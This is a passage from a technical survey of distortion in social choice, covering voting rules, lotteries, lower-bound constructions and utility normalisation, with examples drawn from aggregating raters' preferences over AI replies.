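### Only the majority winner of each pair

Instead of asking follow-up questions, an organiser can ask different voters about different pairs of candidates and add up the answers. The organiser then has totals for each pair but no voter's ranking. How much this loses depends on how detailed the totals are.

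If the organiser learns only which candidate won each contest, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below Copeland's 5. To see why, suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The cycle is symmetric, so we can assume the rule picks a. Now suppose the candidates are on a line, with b at −2, c at 0 and a at 2. Half of the voters are at 0 and rank c, a, b. The other half are at −1 and rank b, c, a. The average cost is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 for a and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for c, a ratio of 5.

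Two of the three contests are tied in this example. Adding a few voters who rank a, b, c and are equally far from all three turns the ties into majorities and hardly changes the ratio. Almost every voter prefers c to a, but the organiser knows only that a majority does.

A lottery based on the same information can do somewhat better. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports from earlier work that the optimal distortion is then 4.

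### Exact vote shares

Now suppose the organiser knows what share of voters prefers each candidate in every pair. Developers of language models often collect this kind of feedback. A maximal lottery, which no candidate is expected to beat head to head, has distortion 3, and no other lottery based on these shares can guarantee a lower distortion.

Cai and colleagues prove the lower bound by placing the best candidate, c*, among many ordinary ones. Each voter ranks the ordinary candidates in random order and puts c* at the top or bottom with equal probability. Voters then split evenly on every pair, so the shares don't identify c*, and with many candidates the lottery will almost always pick another one. The voters who rank c* first are at the same point as c*, at distance 1 from all the ordinary candidates. The others are at distance 1/2 from every candidate. The average distance from the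 voters is therefore 1/4 for c* and 3/4 for an ordinary candidate.

For deterministic rules with exact shares, the optimal distortion is 3 for up to four candidates and still unknown for five or more. Charikar, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond*, proved that it is at least 3.1128 for five or more candidates and found a rule that guarantees at most 3.9312 for any number. Lin and Wang have since narrowed the general range to 3.1828–3.8284. For five or six candidates, their upper bound is 3.3346.

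The lower bounds extend the idea behind the three-way cycle. Different profiles can produce the same shares, and a deterministic rule must elect the same candidate in all of them. Lin and Wang used a computer to help construct such a set of shares for 17 candidates. Whichever candidate the rule elects, some profile with those shares gives that candidate a distortion of at least 3.1828. A symmetric cycle would not have worked, because every candidate in it has a distortion of at most 3 once the shares are known.

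For the upper bound, Lin and Wang compare the winner with each rival through chains of other candidates. In a knockout, each further link adds 2 to the bound, but they choose the comparisons so that the bound doesn't depend on the chain's length. Their rule reaches its worst case of 3.8284 even with two candidates. It accepts any candidate backed by at least 41.4% of the voters, so a fixed tie-break may elect the one with less support. The figure may therefore be partly an artefact of how the rule chooses among acceptable candidates.

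### Totals for three or more candidates

Totals for triples would reveal the hidden candidate, c*, because it never comes second in any group of three. To keep it hidden, the adversary has to make it come first, second and third equally often. Cai and colleagues do this by having a quarter of the voters rank c* first and each of the others rank it above a random third or so of the ordinary candidates.

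The voters who rank c* first are again at the same point as c*. The others are at distance 1/2 from c* and from every candidate they rank above it, and at distance 3/2 from those they rank below it. The cost is now 3/8 for c* and 7/8 for an ordinary candidate, so the ratio falls to 7/3. In general, if a share h of the voters can rank c* first without giving it away, the ratio is

1 + 1/(1 − h).

The largest possible h is 1/2 when the organiser has totals for pairs, 1/4 for triples and 1/6 for groups of four.

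A lottery over candidates can achieve a distortion of 7/3 using only voters' favourites among sets of three. Cai and colleagues use a stable 2-lottery, which is defined by a game. One player draws two candidates from the lottery, an opponent chooses a third, and a random voter picks her favourite of the three. The lottery is stable if the opponent's candidate wins at most a third of the time, whichever candidate he chooses. To compute the lottery, the organiser needs to know only how often each candidate is the favourite in each triple, so no voter has to rank anything. However, there are many more triples than pairs to ask about, since twenty candidates form 1,140 triples and 190 pairs.

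The best known results for each kind of total are:

| What the organiser knows | Best deterministic distortion | Best distortion of a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner of each pair | 5 | 4 |
| Vote shares for each pair | Between 3.1828 and 3.8284 | 3 |
| Rankings of each triple, in total | Between 3 and 3.8284 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |
| Rankings of each group of four, in total | Between 3 and 3.8284 | 11/5 = 2.2 |

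The intervals for triples and groups of four combine the general lower bound of 3 with the upper bound from the rule for pairs, which still applies because the pairwise shares can be computed from larger groups. Charikar and colleagues show that deterministic rules approach 3 slowly as the groups get larger. Their bound on the excess over 3 shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the group size, so halving it takes groups about sixteen times as large.

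Their rule uses only how often each candidate is the favourite or the least favourite in each group. Charikar and colleagues suggest that developers who now have people rank four to nine AI responses might do as well by asking only for the best and the worst. The idea is reasonable to test, but the bound is too loose to support it for groups of that size. The idea also depends on asking about many different groups, because if people give first and last choices from one fixed list, distortion still grows with the length of the list.

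## Drawing the winner at random from complete rankings

When voters name only a favourite, the best lottery guarantees an expected distortion of 3 − 2/m, which approaches 3 as the number of candidates m grows. With complete rankings, a lottery can guarantee about 2.125 for any number of candidates. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.1126, so the best possible guarantee is known to within about 0.012.

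### Compromises that nobody ranks first

Complete rankings don't help much if the rule still elects only first choices. Seddighin and Seddighin give an example in which every voter has a different favourite and ranks the same candidate, z, second. With 100 voters, z is at the centre of a star, each favourite is at the end of its own spoke of length 1, and each voter is halfway along her favourite's spoke. Each voter is then 1/2 from both z and her favourite, and 3/2 from the other 99 favourites. The voters' average distance is 0.5 to z and 1.49 to each favourite, a ratio of 2.98. With n voters the ratio is 3 − 2/n whichever favourite wins, so no lottery over first choices can guarantee a ratio below 3 by a fixed margin for every n.

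This limit applies to Random Dictatorship, Plurality Veto and instant-runoff voting, all of which elect somebody's first choice. In this example, z is easy to find from the rankings, since 99 voters out of 100 prefer z to any given favourite. But rules that use only head-to-head vote shares cannot get distortion below 3 either. A lottery that does must therefore use more than those shares and sometimes elect a candidate nobody ranks first.

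### A game between two candidate-pickers

Maximal lotteries, which Kreweras introduced in 1965, come from a game between two players. Each player picks a candidate, and a randomly drawn voter chooses the one she prefers. The player who picked that candidate wins. If both picked the same candidate, each wins with probability 1/2. A maximal lottery is a way of picking a candidate at random that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Because the game treats both players alike, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

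If one candidate beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always picks that candidate. The game is more interesting when majorities form a cycle. Suppose 20 voters rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c |
| 7 | b, c, a |
| 8 | c, a, b |

Candidate a beats b by 13 votes to 7, b beats c by 12 to 8, and c beats a by 15 to 5. The margins are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 of the electorate. Let p_a, p_b and p_c be the lottery's probabilities. An opponent who always picks a gains 0.3 against b and loses 0.5 against c, so they break even if 0.3·p_b = 0.5·p_c. An opponent who always picks b breaks even if 0.2·p_c = 0.3·p_a. These two conditions give the ratio 2 : 5 : 3, or 20% for a, 50% for b and 30% for c. An opponent who always picks c also breaks even, since 0.5·0.2 = 0.2·0.5. Each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.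 Candidate c has the most first choices, but b is the most likely winner because the largest margin is between a and c.

Adding a candidate can raise these probabilities for existing candidates. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) gives an example with three voters, two of whom prefer a to b, so b has no chance of winning. When a third candidate is added and completes a symmetric cycle, b's probability rises to 1/3. Under Random Dictatorship, a new candidate can never raise an existing candidate's chance of winning.

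### Why 2 is out of reach

The tied election with two candidates shows that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below 2. In 2017, Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured that some lottery achieves 2. Pulyassary and Swamy (2021) refuted this by proving a lower bound of 2.0631 with seven candidates, and Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2022) refuted it with a family of elections that gives a lower bound approaching 2.1126 as the number of candidates grows.

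Three candidates are enough to see that 2 is impossible. Suppose 20 voters are nearly split between a and b, with c as a compromise:

| Number of voters | Ranking | Distances to a, b, c if c is best | Distances to a, b, c if a is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, c, b | 1/2, 3/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 9 | b, c, a | 3/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | c, a, b | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 3/2, 1/2 |
| 1 | c, b, a | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

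Both sets of distances fit the rankings and satisfy the triangle inequality. The profile is symmetric in a and b, so we can assume that the lottery gives them equal probability. In the first metric, the total distance from the voters to a, and likewise to b, is 2.22 times the total distance to c. The expected ratio is therefore at most 2 only if c wins with probability at least 2/11, or about 18%. In the second metric, the total distance to b is 2.82 times the total distance to a, and the total distance to c is 2.64 times that to a. Here the expected ratio is at most 2 only if c wins with probability at most 12.5%.

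No lottery meets both conditions. The one that best balances them elects c about 16% of the time and has an expected ratio of about 2.026 in both metrics. To do better, the organiser would need to know whether c is a real compromise or as bad as the losing side's candidate, but can't tell from the rankings.

### Mixing two lotteries

A maximal lottery alone has distortion 3, but *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* shows that its distortion gets close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are clustered around the best candidate, c\*. In that case, if far more than half of the voters prefer x to y, some voters in the cluster must be among them, so x cannot be much further from c\* than y is.

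One rule that uses this information is Random Consensus Builder. The organiser picks a voter at random and goes through her ranking from the bottom up. Each candidate reached eliminates everyone it beats by a large margin, and the last candidate reached wins. A suitable mixture of this rule and a maximal lottery has distortion at most 2√2, or about 2.83. The paper's best mixture replaces Random Consensus Builder with RaDiUS, in which a random voter picks her favourite from a set of candidates with strong head-to-head records. That mixture has distortion at most 2.753, the best guarantee until August 2026.

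### Half maximal lottery, half veto

Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, then independently reached a distortion of 2.5 with the same rule. A fair coin toss decides whether the winner is drawn from a maximal lottery or from a veto lottery, which is based on a continuous version of Plurality Veto.

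Each candidate starts with a score equal to its first-choice share. All voters then veto at once, and each steadily lowers the score of her least favourite among the candidates who still have any. The total score falls from 1 at time 0 to 0 at time 1. A candidate's probability of winning is twice its average score over this period. (The factor of 2 makes the probabilities add up to 1.)

In the earlier example with seven raters, three raters preferred a religious reply, r, and the other four split their first choices among three secular ones. The two lotteries and their mixture give:

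| Reply | First-choice share | Veto lottery | Maximal lottery | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 42.9% | 32.1% | 0% | 16.1% |
| s1 | 28.6% | 48.8% | 100% | 74.4% |
| s2 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 7.1% |
| s3 | 14.3% | 4.8% | 0% | 2.4% |

The proof uses biased metrics, which describe a worst case by each candidate's distance from c\*. Fix a threshold t, and call a candidate near if it is at most t from c\*, and far otherwise. Two quantities matter:

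- q is the share of voters who rank some candidate above another that is more than t closer to c\*.
- ℓ is the probability that a random voter ranks the lottery's winner below every near candidate.

In a biased metric, a voter counts towards q exactly when she is more than t/2 from c\*. She ranks the winner below every near candidate exactly when her distance to the winner exceeds her distance to c\* by more than t. Over all thresholds t, q integrates to twice the cost of c\*, and ℓ integrates to the lottery's expected extra cost. If ℓ ≤ λq at every threshold, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

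For the maximal lottery, ℓ is at most 1/2, because c\* is near and a random voter prefers c\* to the lottery's winner at most half the time.

It is also at most q. Let P be the probability that the winner is far, and suppose the lottery can produce both near and far winners (the other cases are easier). Draw a near candidate N and a far candidate F from the two parts of the lottery. A random voter prefers N to F at most half the time, because otherwise an opponent could beat the lottery by playing only the lottery's near part. This gives ℓ ≤ P/2.

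Now compare N with c\*. A voter who prefers N to c\* must prefer N to F or F to c\*. The first has probability at most 1/2 and the second at most q. A random voter therefore prefers the lottery's winner to c\* with probability at most

(1 − P)·(1/2 + q) + P·q = 1/2 + q − P/2.

This probability must be at least 1/2, because c\* cannot beat a maximal lottery. So P/2 ≤ q, and ℓ ≤ q follows.

**The veto lottery.** Suppose a far candidate j still has a positive score. If a voter ranks every near candidate above j, her least favourite remaining candidate must be far, so she is lowering a far candidate's score. The total score S of the far candidates therefore falls at a rate at least equal to the share of such voters. At each moment, the contribution to ℓ is at most 2·S times the rate at which S falls, which is the rate at which S² falls. Over the whole process, ℓ is at most the starting value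 of S², the square of the far candidates' first-choice share. Everyone who ranks a far candidate first puts it above c\* and so counts towards q. That share is therefore at most q, which gives ℓ ≤ q².

The two bounds complement each other:

| q | Veto lottery, q² | Maximal lottery, min(q, 1/2) | Average | Average divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
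| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.75 |

The last column never exceeds 3/4, so the distortion is at most 1 + 2·(3/4) = 2.5. When q is small, voters broadly agree about which candidates are far from c\*, and their vetoes remove those candidates quickly. When q is large, the maximal lottery's limit of 1/2 becomes the binding one.

Changing the weights of the two lotteries wouldn't guarantee a distortion below 2.5. Ye constructs a profile that is consistent with two metrics. In the first, the maximal lottery's distortion is close to 3 and the veto lottery's is close to 2, and in the second these are reversed. If the veto lottery has weight w, the mixture's distortion is, in the limit, at least 3 − w in the first metric and 2 + w in the second, and one of these is always 2.5 or more. This remains true if the weight depends on the profile, or if the veto lottery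 gives more weight to some moments than to others.

### Stable lotteries

The next improvements use a single lottery from a modified version of the game that defines the stable 2-lottery. In a stable k-lottery, the first player draws k candidates instead of two, and the opponent's candidate wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). A stable 1-lottery is a maximal lottery, and as k grows, the stable k-lottery approaches Random Dictatorship.

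The extra draws limit the most troublesome voters, who prefer c\* to every candidate the lottery might elect. An adversary can put these voters at the same point as c\*, where they add nothing to its cost but make every other winner costly. Under a maximal lottery, up to half of the voters can be like this. Under a stable 2-lottery, the limit is a third. But if k is too large, the opponent has to beat so many draws that the game gives little weight to a candidate whom most voters rank high but not at the top. Cai and colleagues found the exact distortion of a stable k-lottery for every k of 2 or more:

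1 + (2/k)·[1 + (k − 1)·(k + 1)^(−1/(k−1))].

It is 7/3 for k = 2 and k = 3, then rises to 2.38 for k = 4 and 2.58 for k = 10.

For each voter, the proof compares the lottery's extra distance with the distance to c\*. The comparison fails for some voters but holds with slack for others, and a property of stable lotteries lets the proof use that slack to cover the failures. If the organiser draws k + 1 candidates from the lottery and a random voter picks her favourite, that favourite has the same distribution as a single draw. A correction based on the difference between the two draws can therefore offset the failures and still average to zero over the electorate.

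Shah makes the number of draws random. The player draws 1, 2, 9 or 10 candidates, with fixed probabilities that a computer search helped to choose. Small numbers make the rule respond to candidates in the middle of voters' rankings, and large numbers to candidates near the top. The organiser must find one lottery that works for the whole range. Mixing separate stable lotteries does not give the same guarantee, because repeated draws from the mixture combine candidates from different lotteries. The distortion is at most 2.1441, and no fixed distribution of the number of draws can bring it below 2.136.

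If a voter prefers the opponent's candidate to a share r of the lottery, the voter prefers that candidate to all k independent draws with probability r^k. Cai and colleagues go further by replacing r^k with any continuous, non-decreasing function g(r). Whichever candidate the opponent names, the lottery must keep the average of g(r) over voters at or below the average value of g from 0 to 1. The first version of their paper reached a distortion of 2.13713, which Ghasemi and colleagues cite, and the current version proves 2.1248. A computer-checked proof in Lean puts the best distortion in this family between 2.12465 and 2.12466.

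Shah obtained the proofs with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cai and colleagues credit that model, and later GPT-6 Astra, with the main ideas of their analysis.

| Lottery | Year | Distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 2015 | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS | 2024 | 2.753 |
| Equal mixture of maximal and veto lotteries | 2026 | 2.5 |
| Stable lottery with 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws | 2026 | 2.1441 |
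| Stable lottery with an optimised curve, first version | 2026 | 2.13713 |
| Stable lottery with an optimised curve, current version | 2026 | 2.1248 |

Further progress requires a different kind of lottery or a stronger lower bound. Cai and colleagues find the election used to prove the 2.1126 bound so unnatural that they doubt a natural rule would match it exactly.

Short ballots weaken the guarantee. With 100 candidates, the best first-choice lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 2.98. If voters rank a share x of a very large field, the lower bound from the cyclic profile approaches 2 + (1 − x)², so they would have to rank at least 65% of the candidates to match 2.1248. Even with ten candidates, ranking six is not enough, because the lower bound is then 2.13.

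### Drawing from a short list

The best lotteries may spread probability unevenly over many candidates, which makes the draw hard to explain or check. An organiser could instead publish a short list of candidates, possibly with repeated names, and draw one entry with equal chances. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* proves that a list of constant length can keep distortion below 3 by a constant margin, however many voters and candidates there are.

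A list of enough draws from a maximal lottery has a positive chance of having distortion at most 3 + ε, so such a list must exist. The number of draws needed depends only on ε. The paper then combines this list with a similar approximation to a stable lottery, which does well where the maximal lottery does badly. It also shows that any candidate a maximal lottery might elect has distortion at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. Random Dictatorship, by contrast, can elect a candidate who is almost arbitrarily bad.

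Jia and Peng (2026), in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, developed a general way to compress lotteries into short lists, and Seddighin and Seddighin report that 164 entries suffice to beat a distortion of 3. Seddighin and Seddighin's own method needs only two candidates, if the organiser can give them unequal odds. It guarantees 3 − ε, but ε is so small that one would have to take the logarithm of 1/ε about 4,000 times to reach an ordinary number. The organiser can also compute the best pair and odds for the actual ballots, which may do much better than this guarantee. It is still unknown whether a fair coin toss between two candidates can always beat 3.

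A draw between two candidates cannot guarantee a distortion below 7/3. In some elections, whichever two the organiser picks, at least about two thirds of the voters prefer some third candidate, c, to both. Each voter could be at distance 1 from c and from everyone she ranks above c, and at distance 3 from everyone she ranks below c. The average distance to c is then 1, and the expected average distance to the winner is at least about 1 + 2·(2/3) = 7/3. For a list of K candidates, the corresponding bound is 1 + 4/(K + 1), which is below the general limit of 2.1126 from K = 3 onward.

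The guarantee for two candidates is much better when one of them is popular. If a share s of the voters rank b first, Seddighin and Seddighin achieve

3 − 2s²/(1 − s + s²),

which is 2.85 for a share of 25% and 7/3 for 50%. They elect b with probability s/(1 − s + s²). Otherwise they elect a candidate found by a weighted version of Plurality Veto, in which everyone vetoes but only the voters who don't rank b first hand out points. Candidate b can be a bad choice only if its own supporters are far from c\*, and the other candidate only if the remaining voters are. The odds balance these two risks.

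The best first-choice lottery gives b the same probability, and has the same distortion, in the limit where the remaining first choices are spread over very many candidates. With complete rankings, the organiser can therefore replace those many possible winners with a single candidate without weakening the guarantee.

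## When raters share no common space of distances

All the guarantees so far assume that voters' costs behave like distances. Rankings alone can't disprove this, since every profile of complete rankings fits some metric. One such metric places each voter at distance 1 from her first choice, 2 from her last, and evenly spaced distances in between from the rest. Any two voters, and any two candidates, are at distance 2 from each other. All these distances lie between 1 and 2, so every detour through a third point has length at least 2, and no direct route is longer than 2. The triangle inequality therefore holds whatever the rankings are.

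### What the assumption forbids

The assumption does restrict how strongly voters can feel. For any voters u and v and candidates x and y, the two-voter form of the triangle inequality gives

d(v, x) − d(v, y) ≤ d(u, x) + d(u, y).

The assumption that voters' costs are distances in a common space requires only that the difference between one voter's costs for two candidates never exceed the sum of another voter's costs for them. If this holds for every two voters and every two candidates, we can define each missing distance, whether between two voters or two candidates, as the length of the shortest route through the known distances, and the result is a metric.

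The two replies to the grieving user show how costs can break it. Suppose half of the raters are easygoing and have a cost of 0.1 for either reply. The other half are devout, with a cost of 0 for the religious reply and 1 for the secular one. Each devout rater's two costs differ by 1, but each easygoing rater's two costs add up to only 0.2, so no space of distances can contain both groups. If the easygoing raters all name the secular reply when asked for a favourite, the vote is tied. If the developer then picks the secular reply, the average cost is 0.55, which is 11 times the average of 0.05 for the religious reply. If the costs were distances, the ratio in a tie between two candidates could never exceed 3.

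*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* points out that the assumption that costs are distances in a shared space can fail even in the two applications that motivate it. People choosing a site for a public facility may care whether it is on their way to work, and voters may follow their parents or friends, or trust one politician more than another. Costs may also grow faster than distance. Suppose two possible sites are 2 km apart and each resident's cost is the square of her distance. A resident at one site has costs of 0 and 4, and a resident halfway between the sites has a cost of 1 for each. If these costs were distances, the first resident's costs could differ by at most the sum of the second's, which is 2, but they differ by 4. If half of the residents live in each place, the worse site has five times the total cost of the better one.

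To test the assumption, an organiser would have to compare one person's gap with another person's costs, measured from a meaningful zero. The choice of zero matters because adding half of the largest gap in any table of costs to every entry makes the inequality hold without changing anyone's strength of preference. The two-voter table with unrestricted costs gave a ratio of 100 when ε was 0.01. Adding 0.5 to each entry turns those costs into distances and lowers the ratio to 1.98. The assumption is therefore easy to meet when raters are fairly dissatisfied even with their favourite replies, but the ratios are small in that case anyway. It is hard to meet when some raters find several replies nearly perfect.

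### Whose unit of cost

In some applications the distances are real. Gkatzelis and colleagues mention customers and possible sites for a facility, where the distance can be physical, or the time or money it takes to get there. For politics, Anshelevich and colleagues describe axes from liberal to conservative and from libertarian to authoritarian. Those distances are a modelling device, and the axes would be even harder to identify for replies to a bereaved person. A guarantee for every consistent metric covers the true costs only if they satisfy the inequality above, which limits Kempe's argument that it hardly matters whether the distances are real.

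Adding up costs also assumes that one unit means the same for everybody. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), people's utilities are comparable exactly when we can read them all as amounts of one common unit that we can define without knowing anyone's preferences. A planner who accepts conditions like those in Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice will then maximise the sum of these utilities. The most widely studied ways of aggregating people's preferences over risky options all fit this description and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. Economists can express each household's wellbeing as an amount of money at common reference prices, but the paper shows that these amounts may still not be comparable, and that adding them up can then favour the wrong policy.

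In metric distortion the common unit is length, and the triangle inequality limits how much voters' scales can differ. In the tied election, voter 2 has costs of Δ and 0, and voter 1 has a cost of Δ/2 for each candidate. Multiplying voter 2's costs by ten leaves her ranking unchanged but widens the gap between her costs to 10Δ. The triangle inequality doesn't allow this, because the gap can't exceed the sum of voter 1's costs, which is still Δ. The metric assumption therefore rules out voter 2 caring ten times as much. Anyone who finds this assumption too strong has to fix the voters' scales in some other way.

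### Utilities that add up to one

Utilitarian distortion does this without any geometry. Each voter v has a utility u_v(c) of at least 0 for each candidate c, where higher is better. Her utilities must agree with her ballot and add up to 1 over all m candidates. The welfare of a candidate is its average utility over the voters, and the utilitarian distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio

(highest welfare of any candidate) / (expected welfare of the winner).

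Some normalisation is necessary because a single voter could otherwise decide everything. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives an example in which all voters but one prefer the same candidate. If the last voter's utility for the other candidate is unbounded, so is the loss from choosing the majority's candidate. One normalisation requires each voter's utilities to add up to 1, so voters can differ only in how they divide a fixed total. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, compare this requirement to "one voter, one vote", since nobody can overshadow the others by claiming enormous values.

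This choice affects the result, because the unit of utility now depends on which candidates are offered. Suppose three quarters of the raters want the secular message, one quarter want the religious one, and each rater values only the message she wants. If the developer offers each message once, the welfare is 0.75 for the secular reply and 0.25 for the religious one. If the developer offers three wordings of the secular message, a rater who likes them equally has a utility of 1/3 for each. Every reply then has a welfare of 0.25, so electing the religious one counts as no loss. Scaling each rater's utilities to run from 0 to 1 instead, which is called unit-range normalisation, would keep the welfare at 0.75 and 0.25, but it appears less often in the literature.

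### One winner without distances

If there are two candidates, a and b, and half of the voters value each at 1/2 while the other half value only b, the welfare is 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b. Choosing a gives a ratio of 3, as in the metric model, and a coin toss gives 1.5.

With more candidates, the two models give different distortion bounds. Under plurality, the winner w gets at least 1/m of the first choices. Each voter who ranks w first has utility at least 1/m for w, since no other candidate gives her more, so w's welfare is at least 1/m². No candidate's welfare can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m².

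We can also work out the exact figure. The adversary splits the first choices equally and makes w's supporters indifferent between all candidates. The best candidate c* has its own supporters, who value nothing else, and everyone else ranks it second and values it as much as her favourite. This gives plurality a distortion of

m²/2 + 1,

which is 51 with ten candidates, compared with 19 in the metric model.

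Complete rankings barely help a deterministic rule. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch a proof that no such rule can do better than the order of m², and a slightly simpler profile is enough. Let every voter rank the same candidate z second, and divide the first choices equally among the other m − 1 candidates. If the rule elects z, every voter may value only her first choice, which leaves z with a welfare of 0 and an infinite distortion. If it elects anyone else, that candidate's supporters may be indifferent between all m candidates, while everyone else divides her utility between her favourite and z. The ratio is then

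m(m − 2)/2 + 1,

or 41 with ten candidates.

Under the metric assumption, a candidate z whom everyone ranks second can be an excellent compromise, and lotteries had to elect such candidates sometimes to get distortion well below 3. If voters with many different favourites all rank z second, the triangle inequality ensures that z can't be much worse than the best candidate. Without distances, a deterministic rule must never elect z, because every voter's second choice may be worthless.

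### Lotteries and the square root of m

A lottery can reduce the distortion to the order of √m, but no lower. The lower bound comes from an election in which √m candidates each get a 1/√m share of the first choices. One of them, c, wins with probability at most 1/√m. An adversary can make the supporters of c value only c and make everyone else indifferent. The welfare of c is then at least 1/√m, while the lottery's expected welfare is less than 2/m, so the distortion is more than √m/2.

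The rule that matches this bound, described in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* (Borodin, Halpern and colleagues, 2022), uses a relative of the stable k-lottery. The organiser draws a group of √m candidates from a lottery over groups. The lottery is chosen so that, for any candidate, the share of voters who prefer that candidate to everyone in the group is at most 1/√m on average. A coin toss then decides whether the winner is a random member of this group or a random candidate from the whole field.

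Let A be the expected welfare of the random group member. The random candidate from the entire field has an expected welfare of exactly 1/m. At most a share 1/√m of the voters prefer c* to everyone in the group, and each of them has a utility of at most 1 for c*. Everyone else values some member of the group at least as much as c*. The welfare of c* is therefore at most

1/√m + √m·A = √m·(1/m + A).

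The rule's expected welfare is half of the expression in brackets, so its distortion is at most 2√m.

For small fields, constants matter more than orders of growth. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, found a way to compute them. They prove that the adversary can always use all-or-nothing utilities, in which each voter divides her total equally among her top r candidates, for some r, and gives the rest nothing. Any utilities that agree with a ranking and add up to 1 are a weighted average of such lists, so the others make no ratio worse. This left them few enough cases to find the distortion of scoring lotteries, which award points for each position on a ballot and elect candidates with probability proportional to their points:

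| Rule | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Random Dictatorship | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Harmonic lottery (1, 1/2, 1/3, … points) | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best scoring lottery | 1.50 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| Lower bound for every lottery | 1.50 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

With four replies, a lottery over complete rankings can therefore keep the loss close to a factor of 2 without any assumption about distances. Among scoring lotteries for four candidates, the best one gives about 72% of its points to first choices and 20% to second choices. Based on orders of growth, one would instead choose the harmonic lottery with some equal probability added for every candidate. That is the best scoring lottery for very large fields, but with four candidates the added probability raises the distortion from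 2.35 to 2.75.

### Longer ballots or rough utilities

For lotteries based on top-k ballots, Borodin and colleagues prove that the best utilitarian distortion is of the order of

max(√m, m/k).

The loss falls as voters list more names, until each lists about √m. With 100 candidates, ten names per voter give the same order of distortion as complete rankings. The organiser only has to fill in the rest of each ballot arbitrarily and then run the group lottery as before.

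The term m/k comes from candidates nobody lists. Suppose each voter lists k candidates, and the listings are spread evenly over half of the m candidates. At least one of the m/2 unlisted candidates, x, wins the lottery with probability at most 2/m. Every voter might rank x in position k + 1 and divide her utility equally among her top k + 1 candidates. The welfare of x is then 1/(k + 1) and the lottery's expected welfare is at most 2/m, so the ratio of the first to the second is at least m/(2(k + 1)).

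First choices alone help little when there are many candidates. Picking a candidate uniformly at random, without looking at any ballots, has a distortion of m, and no lottery over first choices improves on that order. Random Dictatorship does worse, with distortion of order m^1.5. For deterministic rules, longer ballots don't change the order, since plurality already achieves m² with one name per voter. The reverse held in the metric model, where longer ballots helped deterministic rules a great deal and lotteries only slightly.

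Asking how much voters like their favourites helps more than asking for longer lists. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues proposed a rule called PrefThreshold, in which each voter names her k favourite candidates and places her utility for each in one of several ranges. The organiser treats each utility as the top of its range, adds up the values and elects the candidate with the highest total. With m candidates and about log m ranges, the distortion is on the order of m/k. So if voters report on a fixed fraction of the candidates, this deterministic rule has constant utilitarian distortion. No deterministic rule or lottery can achieve that from rankings, even complete ones.

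Mandal, Shah and Woodruff (2020), in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, determined how many bits each voter must send to achieve a target distortion d with m candidates, up to logarithmic factors. If the organiser fixes one question for everybody in advance, each voter must send about m/d bits, even if the winner is drawn at random. Drawing the question at random reduces this to about m/d³, although all voters still answer the same question. With 1,000 candidates and a target of 10, these formulas give 100 bits for a fixed question and one bit for a random one. The logarithmic factors make the true numbers larger, but the gap remains. A complete ranking takes more than 8,500 bits and still can't guarantee a constant distortion.

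Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues also describe a scheme by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each voter names one candidate at random, with probability proportional to her utility for it. With enough voters, the tallies reveal each candidate's welfare, and the distortion approaches 1. Caragiannis and Procaccia had software agents in mind, since people can hardly randomise so precisely. But *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that ordinary noise in people's rankings can reveal the intensity of their preferences in a similar way. PrefThreshold would also be hard for people to use. A rater would have to judge what share of her total satisfaction each reply provides, and the labellers in the study by Ziegler and colleagues struggled with simpler scores.

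### Rules that work in both models

An organiser who doesn't know whether costs are distances could look for a rule with good guarantees either way. Most of the familiar rules fail in one of the two models. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* compares them and adds two new ones:

| Rule | Metric distortion | Utilitarian distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | Order m² |
| Copeland's rule | 5 | Unbounded |
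| Plurality Veto | 3 | At least order n/m |
| Pruned Plurality Veto (new) | 9 + ε | Order m² |
| Random Dictatorship | Below 3 | Order m^1.5 |
| Harmonic lottery | Unbounded | Order √m, up to a log factor |
| Truncated Harmonic (new) | 3 + ε | Order √m, up to a log factor |

Plurality Veto fails in the utilitarian model because it can elect a candidate whom almost everyone ranks second and hardly anyone ranks first. Its distortion then grows with the number of voters. Pruned Plurality Veto first removes every candidate whose share of first choices is below

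ε / ((6 + ε)·m),

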